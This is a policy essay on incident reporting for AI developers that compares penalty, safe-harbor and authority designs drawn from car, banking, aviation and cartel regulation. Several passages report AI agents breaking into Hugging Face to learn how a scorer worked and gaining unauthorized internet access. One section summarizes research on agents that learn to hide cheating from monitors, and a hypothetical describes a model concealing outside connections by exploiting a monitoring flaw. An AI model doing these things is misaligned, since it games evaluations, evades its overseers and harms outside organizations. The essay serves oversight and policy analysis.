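A companion model, Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), separates spending on detection from spending on prevention. It suggests that companies required to report breaches spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them, though the way an authority enforces the requirement can shift spending back toward prevention. More spending on detection would be welcome in AI, unless it reduced spending on keeping agents contained.

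### Fines for carmakers

An American vehicle safety case shows how a company can behave when fines are small compared with the cost of disclosure. A carmaker must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. General Motors staff knew for about a decade of problems with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. In 2014 the company paid a $35 million fine, then the maximum, for reporting the defect late. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

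Suppose that a prompt recall and the resulting lawsuits would have cost General Motors $400 million, and that being caught hiding the defect would have added a $35 million fine. Reporting would then have made financial sense only if the company thought discovery at least 92% likely. Honda paid $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report 1,729 claims of death and injury over 11 years. That December, Congress tripled the maximum fine to $105 million. The public record doesn't show whether carmakers have reported more of their defects since, because it leaves out the ones that stay hidden.

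Makers and operators of automated vehicles have a separate duty to report crashes. The best-documented failure to meet this duty involves Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, another car hit a pedestrian on October 2, 2023 and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle struck her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

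At the time, companies had to report such a crash within one day and update the report on the tenth day. Cruise met both deadlines, but neither report mentioned the dragging. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in a report on November 3. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about it when it filed the first two reports. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million.

The fine was a small part of the consequences Cruise faced after the crash. California revoked its permit to carry passengers without a driver, Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Chapman, *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*, 2024). The state's utilities commission fined it another $112,500 (SFist, *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty*, 2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a criminal case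 that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

The crash itself caused some of those losses, so they can't all be attributed to the concealment. Still, losing permission to operate did far more damage than any of the fines. American AI developers have no comparable permit to lose, but in the EU, the European Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the market.

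Cruise's omission is also hard to explain as a calculated risk. Before filing its first report, Cruise had given NHTSA a video that included the events after the crash, so the chance of discovery was high. People under pressure may leave out the worst fact without weighing the consequences. A higher fine may do little to prevent such omissions, but a form with a specific question about what the vehicle did after the impact might have helped.

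The non-financial terms of the settlement may be the most useful part for AI. For two years Cruise had to report every 90 days on these matters:

- the number of its vehicles on the road and the miles they traveled, by zip code;
- software updates that could affect automated driving;
- traffic violations it knew about, even if the police had issued no ticket;
- the measures it used to judge safety, and its progress against them.

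NHTSA could demand the reports every 60 days instead, and could extend the arrangement for a third year. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. An AI authority could likewise respond to a misleading incident report by requiring regular data on agent runs for the next two years, which would give the company less choice about what to report.

### Banks that must look for trouble

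Financial regulators require banks to look for suspicious transactions so that fewer go unreported through honest ignorance. An American bank that detects signs of money laundering must generally file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes unit, within 30 days. The law protects the bank from customer lawsuits over the report and forbids the bank from telling the customer about it. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023.

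Penalties for failing to monitor can be very large. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to offenses connected with money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. The Justice Department found that the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. TD Bank could not use its failure to notice suspicious payments as a defense, because it had a legal duty to watch for them. The missing-data rule for power plants has a similar effect. An AI law could likewise penalize a developer that runs agents without monitoring them, even if no one proves that an agent misbehaved.

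Heavy penalties can also produce too many reports. The economist Előd Takáts compared this problem to crying wolf, and found in his model that fines can be too high as well as too low. When a bank fears a fine for each report it fails to make, it also reports harmless transactions, which makes it harder for investigators to spot the serious ones.

The number of bank reports is also weak evidence about self-reporting. A bank usually reports its customers' conduct, and the law shields it from their lawsuits, so D is small. An AI developer would be reporting its own failure. The financial regime shows that a reporting duty, legal protection and severe fines can work together on a large scale, but not how large a fine must be to persuade a company to incriminate itself.

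### Pilots who report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

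The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a safety reporting program in 1975 but received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The airline pilots' union said that the FAA must not receive pilots' reports because it could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in April 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The new system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of its results.

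This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on protection, and the difference is large. But AOPA reports that an FAA official also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so the change in who received the reports may not explain all of it.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two separate protections. The first is confidentiality. NASA removes the identity of the person reporting, and the FAA will neither seek a report nor use it for enforcement. The second applies if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

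- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has found no violation by the pilot in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A "should have known" standard would be useful in an AI law, because the time limit for reporting would start even if a company had failed to look for problems.

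Reports to the system grew from about 400 a month in its early days to an average of 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. AOPA says about 42% of reports don't involve a broken rule, so many people report without needing immunity from punishment.

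However, the FAA says that most reports are not checked for accuracy, that they cover only a portion of similar events, and that analysts should generally not use them to identify trends. The annual total fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop doesn't mean that each flight became safer. NASA can also pass on warnings but cannot order repairs.

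The aviation system would have to change considerably to work for AI. It protects individual pilots, whose licenses are at stake, and it excludes accidents and crimes. NASA forwards reports of either to other agencies with the names attached. An agent's break-in at a real company could be a crime, so these rules suit an escape that staff stopped in time much better than the attack on Hugging Face.

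Individual engineers at AI developers could send similar reports. But no regulator can suspend an engineer's license to train models, so immunity from the regulator would offer them little. They would need protection from their employers.

### When the AI system hides the evidence

A developer can report everything it knows and still leave out failures that its AI systems have learned to hide. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, November 2026) models this possibility. The paper concerns AI systems in training, not companies deciding whether to report, and examines what happens when a developer catches its agents cheating and trains them with a penalty for each cheat that a monitor detects.

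The agent in the model receives a series of tasks, some of which are impossible to solve honestly. On each task, it can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way the monitor detects less often, or report that the task is impossible. Each action's payoff is its reward minus its cost. Training makes an action more frequent when its payoff is above average.

In an invented example, success earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task subtracts 0.10 from the total, cheating subtracts 0.02, and hiding the cheating subtracts another 0.03. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 20% of hidden cheating, and the penalty for being caught is losing the reward.

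| Action | Average payoff before the penalty | Average payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Honest work on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Before the penalty, open cheating earns the highest reward on every task. Afterward, honest work earns the most when the agent is confident that it can solve the task, but hidden cheating earns the most on impossible tasks. Honest work earns an uncertain agent 0.90 only if the task is solvable, so the agent does better by cheating and hiding it whenever it estimates more than about a 17% chance that the task is impossible.

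Hidden cheating earns more reward than open cheating if hiding lowers the reward by less than it lowers the chance of detection, here 0.03 against 0.70. The penalty stops cheating on impossible tasks only if the monitor catches nearly all hidden cheating, here more than 95%. Adding a fine to the lost reward makes hiding even more attractive compared with cheating openly. The fine can stop hidden cheating only if the monitor flags such cheating more often than honest work, and in Hochberg's example the fine would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward.

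Hochberg compares two alternatives. The developer can repair the test so that cheating earns no reward, even if undetected. Or it can reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible and check a sample of those reports. The second option resembles a safe harbor, because the agent must gain more from admitting a failure than from hiding it. But in simulations of a single network, honest reports had not replaced hidden cheating by the end of training in about half the runs with one training method and in all the runs with another. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs.

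The results depend on the model's assumptions. The model has one agent and four possible actions, detection rates are fixed, and the disadvantages of cheating and hiding affect training directly. Nobody has tested the conditions on the training of large language models. Hochberg also reanalyzed 266 published training runs in which coding models were trained with penalties from a deception detector. Low deception scores were poor evidence of good behavior, because 75 of the 119 runs with low scores still had a gap of more than 10 percentage points between passing the one test shown to the coding model and passing all the tests.

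However, the same data do not show that penalties increase concealment. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty but in only 13 of 90 runs with the largest one. The size of the penalty may matter less than it does in the model, or these runs may not resemble cases where a developer applies a fix after a failure.

The Hugging Face attack began with the kind of task where the model predicts trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Hochberg says the attack does not prove that training had taught the agents to hide. Because training could teach this, OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample.

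An honest company could therefore report fewer incidents after a training fix because its agents had become better at hiding them. Hochberg wants incident reports to record whether a fix penalized the failure or removed its cause, and whether a monitor the developer had not used in training confirmed the result. If that monitor still finds cheating after the one used in training stops finding it, the agents may be hiding it.

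Companies respond to penalties for different reasons than models in training do. Executives can anticipate an audit, fear prosecution or feel ashamed, and they don't have to discover each of their options by trial and error. The paper is a good reason to ask how a developer fixed its model, but it isn't evidence that fines make executives more secretive.

### Protection that a company can lose

The FAA has a second program, for airlines and other regulated companies, that combines protection with the threat of enforcement. FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) explains that the agency takes no action over a violation if the company:

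- reports it within 24 hours of detecting it, and before the FAA learns of it in another way;
- did not break the rule recklessly or intentionally, and remains qualified to operate;
- stops the violation immediately;
- agrees on a lasting repair with the FAA, then audits itself to check that the repair worked.

If a report does not meet the conditions, the FAA rejects it and can use everything in it as evidence. The FAA may also refuse to protect a company that repeats a violation with the same root cause.

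Under these rules, OpenAI would have lost protection over the 2026 Medicare breach because it waited weeks after detection to report it. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified either, since the FAA does not ordinarily accept reports made in connection with an accident or incident. But OpenAI could have gained protection by reporting the unauthorized internet access that its staff noticed in late May. To keep that protection, it would have had to close the route to the internet and check the repair, which might have prevented the July attack.

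The risk that a report will be rejected weakens the incentive to file it. Suppose that an accepted report costs a company $4 million and a rejected one costs $10 million, and that the company considers the two outcomes equally likely. A report then costs $7 million on average. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine for concealment must exceed $60 million to make reporting worthwhile, twice as much as when acceptance is certain. Vague conditions such as "good faith" therefore discourage reporting by making acceptance less certain. The relief that the White House task force recommended includes a good-faith condition.

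American competition law offers some evidence that protection works well with severe penalties. In 1993, the Justice Department revised its leniency policy for price-fixing cartels. It made immunity automatic for the first member to confess before an investigation began, and protected executives who cooperated. Leniency applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel fines also increased in the 1990s, so the revised policy may not explain the whole rise.

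A cartel member has to worry that another member will confess first, but an AI developer usually has no partner who might report before it does. An exception is when an outside firm tests the developer's models, as Irregular did with Google's Gemini models. If the law protected only the first to report, the developer and the tester would each have a reason to report quickly.

### Audits, whistleblowers and smaller fines

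A safe harbor and a higher chance of discovery each lower the fine needed to deter concealment. The table shows the minimum fine if being caught costs a company $10 million on top of the fine.

| Chance of discovery | Reporting costs $10 million | Safe harbor cuts the cost of reporting to $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $190 million | $70 million |
| 10% | $90 million | $30 million |
| 25% | $30 million | $6 million |
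| 50% | $10 million | None |

Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 25% reduces the necessary fine as much as the safe harbor does. Doing both lowers it to $6 million, not far above New York's $3 million maximum for later violations. A state that cannot agree on fines of $90 million could get a similar result from more inspections and a narrow safe harbor.

Employees can help uncover unreported safety problems at lower cost than auditors because they already know where to look. In December 2015, Congress authorized rewards for vehicle-safety whistleblowers of 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases that bring in more than $1 million. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer whose information led to penalties against Hyundai and Kia over engine defects.

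A similar reward under California's AI law, SB 53, would offer little incentive. Even 30% of the maximum fine would be only $300,000, and an engineer at a leading AI developer could lose far more if dismissed. SB 53 instead bars retaliation against employees who work on the most serious risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. In Europe, the AI Office has had its own whistleblower channel since November 2025.

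Bommasani and colleagues recommend pairing whistleblower protection with safe harbors for outside researchers who test AI models. These safe harbors would make it riskier for companies to conceal failures, since the researchers could find them without the company's help. They would do less to deter companies from concealing failures found in internal tests, which outsiders cannot see.

Whistleblowers can also help an authority tell whether a company hid an incident or missed it, which audits cannot do in Laube and Böhme's model. Testimony like that of the OpenAI employees who alleged pressure to stay quiet about the German wiki could provide this evidence if internal messages supported it. The authority could then heavily fine a company that hid an incident and require one that missed it to improve its monitoring.

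## Can authorities protect and use what they receive?

Penalties and safe harbors can bring in more reports, but an authority then has to store them safely and act on them. Skeptics of compulsory reporting doubt that governments can do either, and expect a collection of sensitive files to attract thieves and go mostly unread. American agencies in other fields have had both problems.

### What a thief could learn

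The most dangerous AI reports describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed. Instructions that bypass a model's safeguards work until the developer changes the model, and they may work on rivals' models too. Details of a developer's security, such as which computers hold a model's weights and who can access them, would help someone plan a theft, and a developer cannot recall stolen weights. Test results can reveal which model gives the most help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and sometimes which tools and instructions brought out that ability. AI agents might also seek such files. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, and a file on how developers monitor their agents could be just as useful to them.

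An authority that collects more detail to understand failures also holds more that a thief could steal. State incident reports need not contain much sensitive information. California's statute, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, requires the same four basic facts as New York's. Developers' summaries of the risks of internal use are more sensitive, and the California statute requires the state to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The EU's AI Office probably holds more dangerous material than either of these, because the European Commission has asked developers how they protect their models from theft.

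### Two break-ins at government systems

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, receives companies' financial reports through a system called EDGAR. Companies can send a test filing first to check that the system will accept it, and some include real, unpublished results. In 2016 hackers got around the login controls and copied thousands of these files. In a 2019 complaint, the SEC alleged that traders who received the information traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

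The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016 but did not learn until August 2017 that the hackers might have profited from it. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chair and now head of the White House's AI task force, disclosed the break-in the next month. In 2019 the SEC told investment funds to keep monthly portfolio data in their own records and file it after the end of each quarter, which left less recent data in EDGAR to steal. The SEC did not require individual accounts with a second proof of identity until September 2025.

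The second break-in happened at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Chemical plants had used its Chemical Security Assessment Tool to submit lists of hazardous chemicals, assessments of their own weaknesses, security plans and the names of people to be screened for terrorist ties. In January 2024 an intruder got in through an Ivanti remote-access device, four days after CISA ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's products. CISA took the system offline and warned the plants in June. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the intruder took anything. But the law authorizing the chemical program had expired in July 2023, so CISA was holding the plants' security plans for a program it could no longer run.

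These two cases show that expertise is not enough to keep intruders out of government systems, though they don't show how often intruders get in. They also suggest that an AI authority should avoid holding some sensitive material. It could tell developers to leave working attack instructions out of a first notice, and inspect the most sensitive material at the developer's offices. The EU's AI Act already requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it. These limits make theft less harmful, but authorities could end up deleting old reports that would have helped explain a later failure.

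### Will anyone read the reports?

Skeptics can point to a case in vehicle safety where the regulator, NHTSA, failed to use information it had received. In 2007, seven years before General Motors recalled cars over a faulty ignition switch, NHTSA obtained a Wisconsin state trooper's report that linked a fatal crash to the switch and to airbags that had not inflated. Congressional investigators found in 2014 that the agency had overlooked the report.

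The evidence from banking is less clear. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the typical bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its suspicious activity reports. Investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so they may use a much larger share.

The authorities now receiving AI reports have very different resources:

| Authority | Staff and money | How reports arrive | What it must publish |
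|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 2 positions and $618,000 a year, as proposed for 2026–27 | Online portal, open to developers and the public | Anonymized totals every year, first due January 1, 2027 |
| New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) | First full-time employee announced in September 2026 | Developers register through an online portal, opened November 10, 2026 | An annual report |
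| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | The Commission's template | Nothing under Article 55 |

The California figures come from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). An analysis of an earlier draft of the law, prepared for the Legislature, estimated that the state's Department of Justice would need eight staff to review the reports and enforce the law. Late amendments sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead, and the analysis did not include that office's costs. The Department of Justice still asked for eight positions. California therefore planned four times as many positions for the department that enforces the law as for the team that receives the reports.

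The same agenda gives reason for caution about technology projects at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES expected to finish a new emergency call network by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 and now expects to finish in 2030. An online form is far simpler, and the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* already links to one. The center handles cyber threats to the state, so the reports at least go to an office with staff who understand computer intrusions.

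New York has had less time to prepare. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the oversight office's first full-time hire on September 21, little more than three months before the law takes effect. The attorney general has since created a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But the oversight office can write its own rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is an important advantage because it may let the office ask for details that the statute omits.

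The AI Office has more staff, but they also write guidance, support research and oversee the rest of the AI Act. They rejected OpenAI's and Anthropic's first documents as insufficient, which shows they read what they receive. But four months after the July break-in, they still had no count of incidents.

### Sorting reports and checking claims

Triage means sorting reports by urgency before investigating them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists triage among the design choices California must make at the start, because early choices will affect how the state manages AI risks for years. It also says California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

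In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California trust developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check whether the companies' claims about risk are true and whether the practices work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California needs a stronger supply of organizations that can do this checking. One of the 13 authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, though both contributed to the report while in earlier jobs.

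Triage can make the workload manageable for a small staff. If 15 developers each filed 80 short notices a year, spending 40 hours on every notice would take 48,000 hours, or about 28 people. Spending half an hour sorting each notice and 40 hours on the most serious 5% would take 3,000 hours. Two employees, who together work about 3,400 hours a year, could do that but would have only about 400 hours left for developers' risk summaries.

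California is currently more likely to receive too few reports than too many. The state decided that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below its threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Reports from the public could still pile up unread, because anyone can submit one through the portal and the office may review them but does not have to. That would be a loss, since outsiders uncovered some of the 2026 incidents.

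The workload may soon grow. In November a state report recommended expanding incident reporting and requiring independent safety testing throughout training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California has also passed laws on independent organizations that assess AI systems and on a register of AI auditors. These outside experts could do much of the checking that two officials cannot, but the office would still need someone who can judge their work.

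### From a report to a warning

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer discovers that a model it uses internally has been hiding connections to outside servers. The model exploited a flaw in a monitoring program that several other developers also use. The developer decides that this meets California's definition of a critical safety incident and files a report.

| Step | What the office should do | What California's reporting rules provide |
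|---|---|---|
| Intake | Record the report and restrict access to it | Four required facts; the developer may correct them later but need not |
| Triage | Notice that other developers may have the same flaw | A duty to review the report, with no deadline |
| Checking | Obtain logs and have an expert reproduce the problem | No power to demand either |
| Repair | Tell the maker of the monitoring program | Nothing specific |
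| Warning | Tell other developers what to look for, without naming the first one or explaining the exploit | Nothing specific |
| Follow-up | Ask who else found the problem and whether they fixed it | Nothing specific |

Checking can also fail if the logs are gone by the time the office asks for them. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but not to carry out any particular investigation or keep any particular evidence.

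The warning is the most valuable step for everyone else, but the law does not provide for it. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the statute does not list developers, other states or foreign governments as recipients. Officials could probably get around this by treating the flaw as a cyber threat, because, according to CounselStack, state law gives the Cybersecurity Integration Center a response team that works with private organizations. Giving the office explicit power to send anonymized warnings would be safer, because its lawyers would not have to settle the question during an emergency.

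Events in 2026 suggest that warning developers about one incident helps them find others. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. They knew what to search for, and an earlier warning might have prompted the same searches before the attack. Warnings also need to cross borders, and Qiao and colleagues found particularly clear gaps in countries' arrangements for exchanging risk information and learning from incidents.

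Sometimes a warning is not enough because the system is still doing harm. Perez notes that American state laws on AI impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give no power to halt a system. Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figure is approximate. California's November recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown, which would give officials a stronger reason to read reports the day they arrive.

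### One incident, several authorities

Duplicate reporting is already common in cybersecurity. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. AI laws add more recipients. Each extra report takes up staff time and creates another file that could be stolen. If five authorities' systems each had an independent 2% chance of being breached in a given year, the chance of at least one being breached would be 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5).

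The usual remedy is a single entry point. A company files one report, and the system sends each authority the parts its own law entitles it to see. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed such a system under the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It would cover reporting under several laws, including those on data protection, the security of essential services and the digital resilience of banks. It was not operating in December 2026, and the proposal allows about 18 months to build it once the law takes effect.

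The proposal does not cover incident reports under the AI Act. If an AI agent broke into a European hospital and copied patient records, the hospital could use the single entry point for its cybersecurity and data protection notices, but the model's developer would still report separately to the AI Office. Officials would then have to match the two reports. Sparing them that work would be reason enough to add the AI Act. But forwarding copies would not make theft less likely, and keeping every report in a single store would make a successful theft much worse. ENISA could limit the damage by deleting its copy once the authorities confirm receipt.

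As another remedy, California may accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also violate state law. But the federal standard need not require any report to California, so this option could reduce companies' paperwork while leaving the state without the information.

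Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could also use an existing platform for financial regulators to share the confidential AI safety reports they receive. New York's AI office is part of its financial regulator, which makes this practical. Sharing would help states with no reporting law of their own, but full reports should go only to states that can protect them, while the others could receive the warnings.

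### How much to publish

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, according to the statute and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Confidentiality helps prevent the exploitation of unrepaired flaws and encourages candor, but if everything stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the authority ignored a report or believed it too easily.

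Annual summary reports are a compromise between publishing incident information and protecting it. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a report to the legislature every January 1 from 2027. New York's office must also publish annual reports, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). California's report must combine and anonymize the incidents and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few developers.

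An authority could still publish useful aggregate figures without describing any flaw, such as how many reports it received, how long developers took to detect and report incidents, how many of the developers' accounts it checked independently and how many warnings it sent. Readers could use these figures to judge the authority as well as the companies. Once a flaw has been repaired everywhere, the authority could publish a fuller description for researchers to study.

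If California's first report lists few or no incidents while the state's attorney general alleges more than 80 losses of control at one company, legislators will have good evidence that the definition of an incident is too narrow.
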